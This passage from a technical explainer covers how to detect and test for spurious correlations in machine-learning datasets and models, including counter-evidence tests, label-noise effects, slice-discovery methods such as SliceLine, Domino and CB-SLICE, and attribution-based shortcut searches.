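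The guarantee covers sums of residuals on the training data, not counts of right and wrong answers. It also requires a model trained without regularisation, which penalises large weights. *Probability calibration*, in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls the guarantee the "balance property" and also limits it to unpenalised models. On new data from the same source, the sums should be near zero if the model hasn't overfitted, but they won't be exactly zero.

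A neural network gives no such guarantee for a feature that isn't one of its inputs. But Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove an approximate version for any model whose loss is close to the lowest possible. A model is calibrated within a group if, for example, 80% of the group's members that it scores at 0.8 really have label 1. They show that

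average calibration gap ≤ 4 · √( (L(f) − L*) / κ )

where L(f) is the model's expected loss, L* is the loss of the best predictor that knows both the input and the group, and κ is a constant that equals 1 for squared error. If the model's loss is within 0.0001 of the best, the gap is at most 0.04. If it is within 0.01, the limit is a much less useful 0.4.

The two ways of counting errors have caused a public dispute. ProPublica reported that a score predicting whether defendants would reoffend had different false-positive rates for black and white defendants. The organisation that produced the score replied that the score was calibrated by race. Both findings can be true, because a false-positive rate covers only defendants who did not reoffend, whereas calibration is checked among all defendants with the same score.

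### The counter-evidence test

*UNMASK* includes a formal version of the split by label. Let y be an item's gold label, ŷ the model's prediction and y_k the label that usually goes with the feature. The test compares how often the model wrongly predicts y_k with and without the feature:

r_present = P( ŷ = y_k | feature present, y ≠ y_k )

r_absent = P( ŷ = y_k | feature absent, y ≠ y_k )

*UNMASK* describes the second rate only as the control rate without the feature. This rate also needs the condition y ≠ y_k, because otherwise the control group would include items for which y_k is the right answer. In the invented data, including them would raise r_absent from 5% to 27.5%.

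The test statistic is

z = (r_present − r_absent) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups and r is the rate for both groups together. Here r is 53/500, or 10.6%, and

z = (0.40 − 0.05) / √( 0.106 × 0.894 × (1/80 + 1/420) ) ≈ 9.3

The test is one-sided because a model that relies on the feature should have a higher rate when the feature is present. *UNMASK* uses a significance level of 0.01, which requires a z above 2.33.

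With more than two labels, the test counts only mistakes in the suspected direction. If a neutral MultiNLI pair contains a negation word, calling it a contradiction counts towards r_present, but calling it an entailment doesn't. It makes sense to report accuracy as well. *Auditing Failure Attribution*, which examines models that judge where another system went wrong, points out that a model can depend on a cue without following it. Accuracy would reveal this dependence, which a count of answers that match the cue would miss.

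A simpler comparison uses only the items that have the feature. Friedman and colleagues took SNLI pairs in which the hypothesis replaces a verb with an opposite, such as "standing" with "sitting", and which are therefore usually contradictions. BERT was right on 99.4% of the pairs that were contradictions and 55.6% of those that weren't. This gap could partly reflect the labels, since the two groups have different ones and BERT may find some labels harder in general. The second group is also probably tiny, with only about 13 pairs if the validation set resembles the training data.

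Friedman and colleagues' results include an exception to their statement that the gap appears for all their features. It occurs in a dataset of question pairs where the task is to recognise paraphrases. Deleted words usually signal that two questions aren't paraphrases, but BERT was slightly more accurate on the pairs that break this pattern (86.8%) than on those that follow it (85.4%).

*UNMASK*'s own results suggest that its test is easy to pass. All ten of its MultiNLI features passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, but when the researchers edited the features out of the text, they confirmed reliance on only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Eight groups of sentiment words in IMDb film reviews also passed, and the edits confirmed reliance on none of them. *UNMASK* therefore doesn't treat a pass as proof that a model relies on a feature, only as a reason to run the more demanding editing experiment.

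It also runs the test on the training data, which provides more counter-evidence examples. However, the model may have memorised some of their labels, which would hide its reliance on the feature. Held-out data are safer if they contain enough of these examples.

### Controlling for other properties

The split by label doesn't control for anything else. If the items with the feature are also longer, for example, length might explain the errors. A logistic regression can include both. Its outcome is whether the model got an item wrong:

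log( P(error) / P(no error) ) = b₀ + b₁F + b₂Y + b₃FY + c · length

F is 1 if the item has the feature, and Y is 1 if its gold label is the one that usually goes with the feature. The coefficient b₁ measures the feature's effect on the log-odds of an error when Y = 0, and b₁ + b₃ measures it when Y = 1. Without the length term, the invented data give b₁ = 2.54, b₂ = 1.56 and b₃ = −5.30. The feature therefore multiplies the odds of an error by 12.7 when Y = 0 and divides them by about 16 when Y = 1.

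The regression needs the interaction term FY because the feature has opposite effects on the two labels. A regression on the feature alone gives an odds ratio of 0.97, where 1 means no effect. Adding the label without the interaction gives about 1.16, and neither ratio differs significantly from 1.

A control that could itself be a shortcut needs its own interaction with the label. For example, if long text pushes the model towards one answer, length will also increase errors for one label and reduce them for the other. Some controls can hide real reliance on the suspected feature. If that feature is the scanner that took an X-ray, controlling for sharpness could have this effect, because the model may recognise the scanner by sharpness.

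The number of errors limits how many controls are practical, and the invented data have only 5 errors among the items with both the feature and label 1. SNLI has three hypotheses for each premise, so errors on hypotheses that share a premise aren't independent, and the standard errors should allow for this.

### What each combination suggests

The table combines the pattern of errors within each gold label and the feature's correlation with the label in the test data. "Towards the usual label" means r_present is higher than r_absent. If the feature has no usual label in the test data, the training data can supply one.

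| Correlation with the label | Pattern of errors | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | More errors towards the usual label | A shortcut, mislabelled or harder items, or sensible use of an informative cue |
| Yes | No difference | Little reliance, or too few counter-evidence examples to detect it |
| Yes | Fewer errors towards the usual label | The model underuses the feature, perhaps because its training data were altered to break the correlation |
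| Yes, without exceptions | Impossible to measure | The test set has no counter-evidence examples |
| No | More errors towards the usual label | A shortcut learned from training data in which the correlation did exist, or a link to another feature that the model uses |
| No | More errors for every label | The feature marks difficult or unfamiliar items |
| No | No difference | No sign that the feature matters |

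HANS, where word overlap no longer predicts the label, belongs in the fifth row.

### Too few counter-evidence examples

The stronger an artefact is, the fewer examples can reveal that a model relies on it. All the SNLI hypotheses with "Nobody" that Poliak and colleagues counted were contradictions, so they can't show whether a model would also label an entailment with "Nobody" as a contradiction.

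Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% with 80% probability, at the 0.01 significance level, requires roughly 65 counter-evidence examples, even with an unlimited comparison group. In the invented data, 8% of items are counter-evidence examples, so a test set of about 800 items would be enough. If a feature appears in 1% of items and has its usual label in 98% of those, only 0.02% of items are counter-evidence examples, and the test set would need around 325,000 items.

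Real test sets can contain too few relevant examples, even for a well-known artefact. *UNMASK* also reports accuracy on one of MultiNLI's development sets, divided by label and by whether the pair contains negation. The hardest group, neutral pairs with negation, has only 87 items. BERT averaged 62.1% on it and RoBERTa 71.3%, a difference of eight items.

### Mislabelled items

Wrong labels are concentrated among the counter-evidence examples. If annotators mislabel 2% of items at random, about 6 of the 320 items with the feature and label 1 end up in the group of 80 with label 0. A model that correctly predicts 1 for these 6 appears to make the mistake the test is meant to detect.

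Label noise can therefore look like reliance on the feature. Suppose a model predicts the true label 95% of the time, with or without the feature. If 6 of the 80 items are mislabelled, r_present would be about 12% and r_absent about 6%. The z-statistic would be about 2, just short of *UNMASK*'s threshold. With a test set ten times as large, the z-statistic would be about 6, and the model would clearly fail the test even though it doesn't rely on the feature.

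Stronger correlations make this worse. Let q be the share of items with the feature whose true label is the usual one, and ε the share of labels that are wrong. The mislabelled share of the apparent counter-evidence examples is

εq / ( εq + (1 − ε)(1 − q) )

With ε = 0.02, this is about 8% for q = 0.8, but 67% for q = 0.99.

The same problem affects training methods that use a first model's errors to find counter-evidence examples and then give them more weight. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) warns that mislabelled examples from the majority can dominate these errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds that the noise may be concentrated in the minority groups, and reports that when it is, one method designed to handle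 label noise does much worse.

In some datasets, more than 2% of the labels are wrong. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked 160 examples from each of four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with a source. Several language models labelled the examples, and two experts reviewed every case where the models' combined answer differed from the original label. The experts found wrong labels in 6.2% to 21.2% of each dataset's examples. The true rates could be higher, because the experts didn't check the examples where the models agreed with the original label. With corrected labels, the measured performance of language models rose by up to 15%.

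Relabelling the counter-evidence examples often takes little work because there are so few. The annotators shouldn't see the old label or the model's answer; Nahum and colleagues' experts saw neither. They should also relabel the examples the model seemed to get right. Checking only the apparent errors can remove errors but never add any, which would make the model look better than it is.

### Harder items

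Counter-evidence examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the feature. A negative film review that contains "brilliant" is often a mixed review, and a model might misclassify it even if the word had no influence on the prediction. This could be why *UNMASK*'s sentiment features passed the counter-evidence test even though removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions.

Researchers can check whether people find the same items harder. Crowd workers did about equally well on both HANS labels, but McCoy and colleagues note that the workers' overall accuracy was 76%, well below the 92% another study had found for crowd workers on MultiNLI. Greater difficulty may therefore explain part of a model's drop in accuracy from MultiNLI to HANS, but not the gap in its accuracy between the two HANS labels. Where several annotators labelled each item, as in SNLI's test set, the error regression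 can include their level of agreement as a rough measure of difficulty.

If researchers can add the cue themselves, they have a more direct control. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gives language models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint towards a wrong option. The simplest measure is how often a model then chooses that option, but this includes questions it would have got wrong anyway. The study therefore also calculates

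P( chooses the hinted option | was right without the hint )

This excludes questions that were too hard for the model from the start. It only works when the same item exists with and without the cue, which an ordinary test set doesn't provide.

### Gaps that even the best model would show

A gap between r_present and r_absent isn't always a flaw. Suppose that in a set of film reviews, 80% of the reviews with "amazing" are positive, compared with 30% of those without it, and nothing else in the text helps to predict the sentiment. The most accurate strategy is to call every review with "amazing" positive and every other review negative. This strategy misclassifies 100% of the negative reviews with the word and 0% of those without it.

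Liu and colleagues prove a general version. For each true label, they compare the average score a model gives to each group with its average score for everyone with that label. The average difference, called the separation gap, satisfies

separation gap ≥ C · Q − O( √(L(f) − L*) )

Q measures how much the label's frequency varies between the groups, and C measures how unpredictable the label is even for the best predictor. As a model approaches the lowest possible loss, the last term disappears and the gap can't fall below C · Q, so better training on the same data won't remove the gap.

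If the input fully determines the label, C is zero, and an ideal model would have no gap. Most NLI pairs should be close to this, since a careful reader can usually work out the answer, so a large gap there is hard to justify. A gap is harder to judge when a scan is compatible with two diagnoses. A doctor would reasonably consider how common each disease is among similar patients, and would also make more false-positive diagnoses in the group where the disease is more common. Counting errors can't settle whether the model should use the feature this way, because that depends on which definition of "spurious" applies.

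### What other test data add

Adding counter-evidence examples to a test set makes the estimates more precise only if the examples are new. Reversing the correlation by giving more weight to the same 80 items would change the overall accuracy but not the uncertainty about the error rate on those items. With 320 new items of that kind, the standard error of the 40% error rate would fall from 5.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

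Data from another source often provide such examples, but they usually differ in other ways too, as Haroon's two sets of Urdu news did.

Specially built test sets such as HANS allow closer control. HANS also shows that models fail more often on some kinds of pair that break the overlap rule than on others. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, BERT correctly rejected 49% of the unsupported hypotheses that repeated the clause after "if" or a similar word, such as "The doctor resigned" when the premise was "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced". It rejected none of those that repeated the other clause, such as "The lawyer danced".

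*UNMASK*'s results for RoBERTa are similarly uneven. On non-entailed pairs, RoBERTa was right 80.5% of the time when the hypothesis was made up only of words from the premise, 30.2% when it was an unbroken run of those words, and 40.7% when it was a complete clause or phrase from the premise. BERT's accuracy on the first type averaged 9.5% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so a single run would not have given a reliable estimate.

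Test sets can also show whether a model fails because it follows the cue or because it can't do the task. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) adds textures to images so that the texture usually matches the object's class in training. In one test set, the object and texture indicate different classes, and the study reports separately how often the classifier chooses each. In another, the texture is weak or absent but the object is visible. A classifier that does well on the second set and chooses the texture's class on the first can recognise the objects but follows the texture when the two conflict.

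## How are artefacts found when nobody suspects the feature?

The counter-evidence test requires researchers to name a feature first, such as negation or word overlap. If they have no candidate, they can use slice discovery, which means searching a model's errors for a slice (a subset of the data whose members share a property) on which the model does unusually badly. This can reveal artefacts that nobody had thought of, but a high error rate has other possible causes.

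### Combinations of recorded properties

If a dataset records properties of its items, such as a patient's age or the type of scanner, a program can try combinations of them. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool called Slice Finder that does this. For each slice, it compares the average loss inside the slice with the average loss outside it. The effect size φ expresses the difference relative to how much the losses vary:

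φ = √2 · (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

One model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, with an effect size of 0.28. For people with doctorates, the loss was 0.56 and the effect size was 0.33.

The search works as follows:

1. Form every slice that one condition can define, such as "sex = male".
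2. Take the slices whose effect size reaches a chosen threshold and test whether their higher loss could be chance.
3. Report the slices that pass.
4. Add a condition to each of the other slices and repeat, until there are enough slices to report.

Slice Finder uses α-investing because the number of tests isn't known in advance, which makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure hard to use. α-investing starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery.

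In the invented test set of 1,000 items, the feature looks harmless until it is combined with the gold label. If loss counts errors, the slice of items with the feature has an effect size of about −0.01, but the slice with the feature and gold label 0 has an effect size of 0.85. No other slice reaches 0.4, a threshold that Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments. Slice Finder combines properties of the input, so it would find the slice with the feature and gold label 0 only if the user added the gold label as another property.

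Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, point out that Slice Finder never splits a slice it has already reported, which could hide a smaller and much worse slice inside it. Their method, SliceLine, gives every slice a score and finds the slices with the highest scores:

score = α · (ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / |S| − 1)

Here ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē the average error overall, |S| the number of items in the slice and n the number in the dataset. The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The weight α sets the balance between them.

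SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores, but no slice can have one at the published algorithm's default of α = 0.5. At that value, the score is half of ē_S/ē − n/|S|, which would be positive only if the slice contained more errors than the whole dataset. In the invented test set, the slice with the feature and label 0 scores −4.1 at α = 0.5 and 2.5 at α = 0.95. Its score is positive only when α is above about 0.78, so a user who chose a lower value would miss this slice.

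Trying every combination would take too long without some way to rule out many of them at once. Adding a condition can only remove items from a slice, so neither its size nor its total error can increase. SliceLine uses this to calculate the highest score that any smaller slice within a given slice could have:

highest possible score = max over s of [ α · ( (n/s) · E(s)/E_total − 1 ) − (1 − α) · (n/s − 1) ]

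The size s ranges from SliceLine's minimum (by default 32 items or 1% of the data, whichever is larger) to the size of the current slice. E_total is the total error in the dataset, and E(s) is the most error that s items from the slice could contain. If the result isn't positive, or is no better than the slices already found, SliceLine skips everything inside the slice. For example, the 320 invented items with the feature and label 1 include only 5 errors. At α = 0.95, no part of this slice with at least 32 items can score above −0.88, so SliceLine doesn't search it.

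SliceLine is therefore guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, whereas Slice Finder stops when it has found enough. Neither can find a property that nobody recorded. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to images, but it first needs data about each image, such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden.

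### Rules that predict mistakes

Another approach is to train a second, simpler model to predict where the first one will fail. Slice Finder can do this with a decision tree, which splits the data by one property at a time. The tree is easy to read, but it puts each item in only one final group, so its slices can't overlap. When Chung and colleagues planted overlapping slices in artificial data, the search over combinations recovered them more accurately than the tree did.

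In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) instead used rules, which can overlap. They described each question by the words in it and in its gold answer, plus broader categories for those words. For questions about images, they added the objects that another program had detected. They learned rules from 90% of the data and kept those that were at least 60% accurate on the rest.

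The 404 rules found for ViLBERT, a model that answers questions about images, covered 14.1% of its errors, while the 81 rules found for RoBERTa on CommonsenseQA covered 60.8%. So even a long list of rules can leave most errors unexplained.

One rule covers "what" questions that mention letters, which ViLBERT got wrong 82.7% of the time. It probably failed because it couldn't read text in images, not because of a dataset artefact. When Gao and colleagues sent these questions to a system that can read text, overall accuracy rose from 69.64% to 69.82%. Other rules revealed problems with the scoring. For example, ViLBERT answered "table" when asked where an apple was, but the expected answer was "on desk".

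### Clusters in a model's representation

When nobody has recorded useful properties of the items in a dataset, researchers can look for groups of items with similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each item, and similar items usually have similar embeddings. Spotlight, a method that d'Eon and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for regions of the embedding space where many items lie close together and the loss is high.

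Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, also uses the gold labels and the model's predictions. It gets its embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. The steps are:

1. Compute an embedding uᵢ for each validation item, and record its gold label yᵢ and the model's prediction ŷᵢ.
2. Assume that the items come from K unknown slices. Each slice S_j has a share of the data, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of embeddings, and its own probabilities for each gold label and each prediction.
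3. Start with a guess at these quantities, and calculate the probability that each item belongs to each slice.
4. Use these probabilities to re-estimate the quantities, and repeat until they settle.
5. Look for slices with many errors, and find text whose embedding is close to theirs.

The third and fourth steps look for the values that maximise this sum, as Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write it:

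Σᵢ log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(uᵢ | S_j) · [ P(yᵢ | S_j) · P(ŷᵢ | S_j) ]^γ

The exponent γ determines how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embeddings. Suppose two slices of equal size fit an item's embedding equally well, and 90% of the items in each have gold label 0. The model predicts 1 for 90% of the first slice and 10% of the second. An item with label 0 and prediction 1 is then 9^γ times as likely to belong to the first slice, which is 9 times for γ = 1 and about 3.5 billion times for γ = 10, the value that Liu and colleagues used. A high γ therefore separates errors from correct answers, but it can group errors that have little else in common.

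Domino treats a barely wrong prediction and a confidently wrong one the same. For text, *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) replaces the gold label with the difference between that label and the model's predicted probabilities. It then compares each slice with 38 linguistic features, such as negation and sentence length, to find what its members share. One group of errors in a grammar test consists of sentences with misused prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on."

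### Slices described in words and concepts

When a method finds only a cluster of images or texts, someone has to work out what its members share. Several methods also produce a description. In DISCERN, which Menon and Srivastava introduced in 2024, one language model describes a group of a text classifier's errors and another checks the description, and these steps are repeated to make the description more precise. In their study, people understood the classifier's systematic errors over 25% better, in relative terms, from these descriptions than from example texts. *UNMASK* points out that such descriptions aren't executable, so a program can't run them directly on a new dataset as it can a word count.

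Liu and colleagues extended Domino to chest X-rays by combining embeddings of the image, the radiologist's report and data about the scan. They describe a slice of errors using words that are more common in its reports than in those of correctly classified X-rays with the same label. In one test, they trained pneumothorax classifiers on data in which medical devices, such as tubes, were correlated with the absence of the disease. They then measured how many of the ten most typical images in a slice belonged to the group that the planted correlation harmed.

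The average share of images with the planted property was 63.8% using images and scan data, 56.7% using images alone, and 56.8% using all three sources, compared with 47.2% among all misclassified images. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Liu and colleagues produced up to five slices and reported the best one. The best of five random sets of ten misclassified images would average about 65%, so the scores are weak evidence that the clustering helped. The descriptions are more encouraging, since words such as "tube" and "line" came up consistently.

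Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a different kind of classifier, a concept bottleneck model. It first predicts whether concepts such as "medium size" or "lake background" apply to an image, and then predicts the label from the concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that matter most for the misclassified images. It scores concept i by how much the prediction ŷ would change if someone set the concept to absent or present:

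Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with concept absent, ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with concept present, ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the model's probability that the concept applies, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images by their predictions for the highest-scoring concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

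On four image datasets with known weaknesses, 78–100% of the top ten images in CB-SLICE's best-matching slices belonged to the right group, compared with 41–86% for Domino on the same concept models. CB-SLICE also found an unexpected cause of errors in Waterbirds, where the known artefact is the background. The model misclassified some land birds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The background can't be the whole explanation, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

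However, CB-SLICE can describe a slice only with concepts it already has. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues added the background to a list of bird parts. If they hadn't suspected the background, the method couldn't have named it.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for patterns in a model's errors, guided by a person's judgements. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. A program might then show a person another error, such as GPT-5's answer that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, and the person would say whether it fits the same pattern. The program uses each judgement to choose the next example.

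They tested this on toxic comments, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B. For comments in the "disagree" category, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy after training on 250 labelled comments out of 12,504 available. This is the best test result from several set-ups, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. Categories based on identity, such as "female" and "christian", were easier to recognise. All the categories were known in advance, so the study shows that a person who has noticed a slice can define it with few labels, but not that the method can find a slice nobody has noticed.

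### Errors as stand-ins for unknown groups

Some training methods use a model's errors without identifying what they have in common. In the invented test set, 260 of the 1,000 items break the usual link between feature and label, because they either have the feature and label 0 or lack it and have label 1. Of the model's 94 errors, 68 are on such items. Giving extra weight to the errors would therefore mostly add weight to items that break the link, even if nobody knew what the feature was.

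*Just Train Twice* (2021) applies this idea to the training data:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, usually for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model in which each of these examples counts λ times.

Environment inference, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel introduced in 2021, also starts with an ordinary model. It divides the training examples into groups so that the corrections the model's outputs need differ greatly from one group to another. If the model relies on colour, it should be more confident on examples where colour predicts the right label than on the others. The method tends to separate these two kinds of example, and a second stage of training then looks for a rule that works in both groups.

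Both methods need the first model to do badly on the counter-evidence examples. *UNMASK* left Just Train Twice out of its experiments on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic comments, because BERT's error rate of about 3% was too low for the method to converge. This is probably the training error rate, since the same model was wrong on about 7% of the test data. An error rate of 3% on about 269,000 training comments still gives around 8,000 errors, but each would have to count about 32 times for the errors to have as much total weight as the other comments. That could make training unstable, especially if many of the errors are mislabelled comments. The model may also have memorised many of the counter-evidence examples, which would then get no extra weight.

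On language inference, Just Train Twice raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by about 6 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2. Both models also got worse on SNLI, BERT by 4.7 points and RoBERTa by 2.4. *UNMASK* suggests that RoBERTa's errors reflect more difficult problems than simple shortcuts, so giving those errors more weight doesn't help.

In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) address the shortage of errors by making the first model rely more on the spurious correlation. They train it with a strong penalty on large weights, so it can learn only a simple rule. They choose the penalty strength at which the model's confidence in the correct label varies most within each class. The model should then have high confidence in the correct label for examples that fit the correlation and low confidence for counter-evidence examples.

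They tested this on photographs from six classes, each of which usually appeared in a particular setting, such as birds on grass. With ordinary training, accuracy on the training images that fitted the correlation was only 0.1 percentage points higher than on those that didn't, so looking for training errors would have revealed almost nothing. With the strong penalty, the gap was 23 points.

FACTS then clusters the images in each class by their CLIP embeddings and the biased model's outputs. On the version of the data with the strongest correlation, it scored 0.62 on the same top-ten measure, compared with 0.27 for Domino. Its slices included birds on water and birds at sunset. The method assumes the spurious feature is easier to learn than the real one. If that isn't true, a stronger penalty could suppress the shortcut instead of exposing it.

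### Testing the search methods

Researchers usually test these methods on slices with a known artefact or a problem they planted. Chung and colleagues planted problems by reversing half the labels in randomly chosen parts of the data. This tests whether a method can find concentrated errors, though the errors came from wrong labels rather than a shortcut.

The usual score is precision at k, with k often set to 10:

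Precision@k = average over known slices of [ max over discovered slices of (share of its top k items that belong to the known slice) ]

This score uses the answer to choose the best match for each known slice, so a method can produce many useless slices without losing points. FACTS makes 36 slices per class, or 216 for six classes, and a person using it on new data wouldn't know which matter. Yenamandra and colleagues therefore also checked whether sorting slices by accuracy puts the relevant ones first, and it mostly did.

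The score also counts only the top ten images in each slice. On one of Konforti and colleagues' Waterbirds models, 72% of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching slices were from the right group, but only 17% of all images in those slices were. Scores from different papers aren't comparable. On Waterbirds, Domino scored a perfect 1.0 in the FACTS experiments but 0.53 on an ordinary network in Konforti and colleagues' tests. Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, where the correlation is strong, so there may have been fewer counter-evidence images to find.

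People can draw the wrong conclusion from a slice even when it matches a known group. Johnson and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing 15 people 40 slices from two slice-discovery methods and asking them where an object-detection model did badly. The slices helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but participants had difficulty forming a correct hypothesis from a set of images. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the study had few participants and used only one type of model.

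### Is an artefact the cause?

Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of problem in their X-ray data: a spurious correlation, a shortage of examples and wrong labels. Each can produce a slice with many errors, and so can items that are simply hard. The table lists signs of each cause and a further check for each.

| Cause | Typical sign | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Errors lean towards the label that usually goes with the property | Break the correlation in the training data without adding counter-evidence examples |
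| Scarce data | Few training examples have the property, whatever their label | Add examples with the same mix of labels |
| Hard items | People also disagree or make mistakes | Ask people to answer the items without seeing the recorded labels |
| Wrong labels | The model's answer often looks right | Have annotators relabel the whole slice without seeing the old labels or the model's answers |

Artefacts and scarce data are hard to tell apart as causes of error, because a strong correlation makes counterexamples rare. In one of Konforti and colleagues' datasets, each image shows two digits and the label is their sum. Of the images with two 1s, they coloured 90% red. The model then often got the sum wrong on the uncoloured ones, although it recognised both digits. Konforti and colleagues attribute this to how few such images there were, but the model might also have learned to rely on red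 to answer "2".

Removing red images from the training data, while keeping the same number of uncoloured ones, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the errors then became less common, rarity alone couldn't explain them. Sagawa and colleagues did something similar when they balanced CelebA. This worked without any new examples from the worst group, which suggests that the correlation had caused many of the errors.

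Even a clear description of a slice may name the wrong property. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues planted wrong labels on frontal X-rays, but the word that stood out in the slices was "portable". The word was a useful clue because portable scanners usually take frontal images, but testing the classifier only on portable scans would have missed the other frontal X-rays with wrong labels.

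## How can one show that a model uses a feature?

A feature can correlate with the labels and with a model's errors without influencing the model's predictions, so showing that the model uses it requires evidence that links it to the predictions. Researchers can look for signs of its influence, which takes little effort but is indirect, or change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. Changing the feature is more convincing if little else changes with it.

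### Saliency maps and influential training examples

Attribution methods estimate what influenced a prediction. A saliency map gives each input word or pixel a score, often based on how much the model's output changes when that word or pixel is changed very slightly. Integrated gradients, a common version, adds up these effects along a path from a blank input to the real one. Other methods score training examples by estimating how the prediction would change if an example had counted for more in training.

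Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two. If I(t, i) is the influence of training example i on the prediction for test example t, one of their methods scores each word w of the training example by the gradient

∂I(t, i) / ∂w

This could reveal, for instance, that a model classifies a harmless tweet as toxic partly because of the exclamation mark in a training tweet that says "shut up!"

They tried these methods on film reviews that contain a mark out of ten. First they edited the marks in 100 reviews to check that their BERT model used them. Deleting the mark changed 9% of the predictions, and replacing a mark r with 10 − r changed 34%. Integrated gradients then placed a number among the five highest-scoring words for 78% of the reviews. The six combined methods did so for between 48% and 99%, so the result depends heavily on the method. A word can evidently get a high score without deciding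 the prediction, since deleting the mark changed so few predictions.

Saliency maps also do little to show that a model uses word overlap. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so highlighting some of those words can't show whether overlap matters. Ordinary training pairs also contain unshared words, so the combined methods can show that the shared ones matter there. With the best combination, the top-scoring training word appeared in both sentences 81% of the time, compared with 17% for a random word.

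Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people find artefacts. They planted artefacts in film reviews, such as particular adjectives or first names that appeared only in positive reviews, and asked nine graduate students to identify them. In each task, the students saw ten misclassified reviews and could try their own inputs on the model. They identified 3.7% of the artefacts with influential training examples, 31.6% with saliency maps and 47.0% with both. They also queried the model most often when they had both, so their own experiments may explain part of the advantage. Even with both, they missed more than half of the artefacts, although these were strong enough to determine the training labels.

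### Comparing several datasets

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate shortcuts from legitimate words automatically. They reasoned that "great" should help with any kind of review, while "Spielberg" should help only with films. Their method has three steps:

1. Score each word by how much attention BERT pays to it when making predictions, with a penalty for rare words.
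2. Do this with the same model on two datasets, and rank the words by the difference between their scores.
3. Replace the top words with synonyms, and keep the words for which this changes the model's accuracy most.

The third step is needed for words like "delicious", which express real sentiment but appear mainly in restaurant reviews. If a model uses the meaning of such a word, replacing it with a synonym should not change the prediction. In one review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

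Crowd workers then judged the top 50 words for each dataset. For film reviews, the share they considered shortcuts was 2% after the first step, 4% after the second and 32% after the third. For restaurant reviews, it rose from 18% to 30% and then 56%. The workers only judged whether a word determines the sentiment, and so whether a model should use it. Their judgements don't show that a model does use it. The evidence for that comes from the attention scores and the synonyms, and both are imperfect. In the kitchen review, for example, the edited sentence refers to keeping "loaf" fresh, and the model may have reacted to the odd English.

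Comparing datasets also can't expose an artefact that they share. *UNMASK* points out that datasets are likely to share artefacts when their makers used similar annotation procedures. For example, crowd workers used negation to write contradictions for both SNLI and MultiNLI, so comparing the two would make "nobody" look like a legitimate feature.

### Removing words until the prediction changes

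Input reduction repeatedly removes the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) introduced the method and found that often only one or two words remain. These reduced inputs make no sense to people, but the model is as confident in its prediction as it was on the full input.

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, used a version of this to search for shortcuts in RoBERTa. They masked words in order of their integrated-gradients score, lowest first, until the predicted label changed. The words still visible just before the change are the trigger. They called a trigger a shortcut if it met three conditions:

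- The model usually predicts the trigger's label for new data that contain it.
- Those predictions are mostly right on data like the training data.
- The model does worse on new examples with the trigger than on new examples in general.

In a model trained on MultiNLI, the word "never" in the hypothesis was a trigger for contradiction. On a harder NLI dataset, the model predicted contradiction for 80% of the pairs containing the word there. The researchers also found that "soon" was a trigger for neutral, which they hadn't seen reported before.

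If a model keeps its answer when its input contains little besides the trigger word, that is stronger evidence that it uses the word than a saliency score is. But, as with the single-word inputs in *Competency Problems*, the word may matter less in a full sentence.

### Edits that change the correct label

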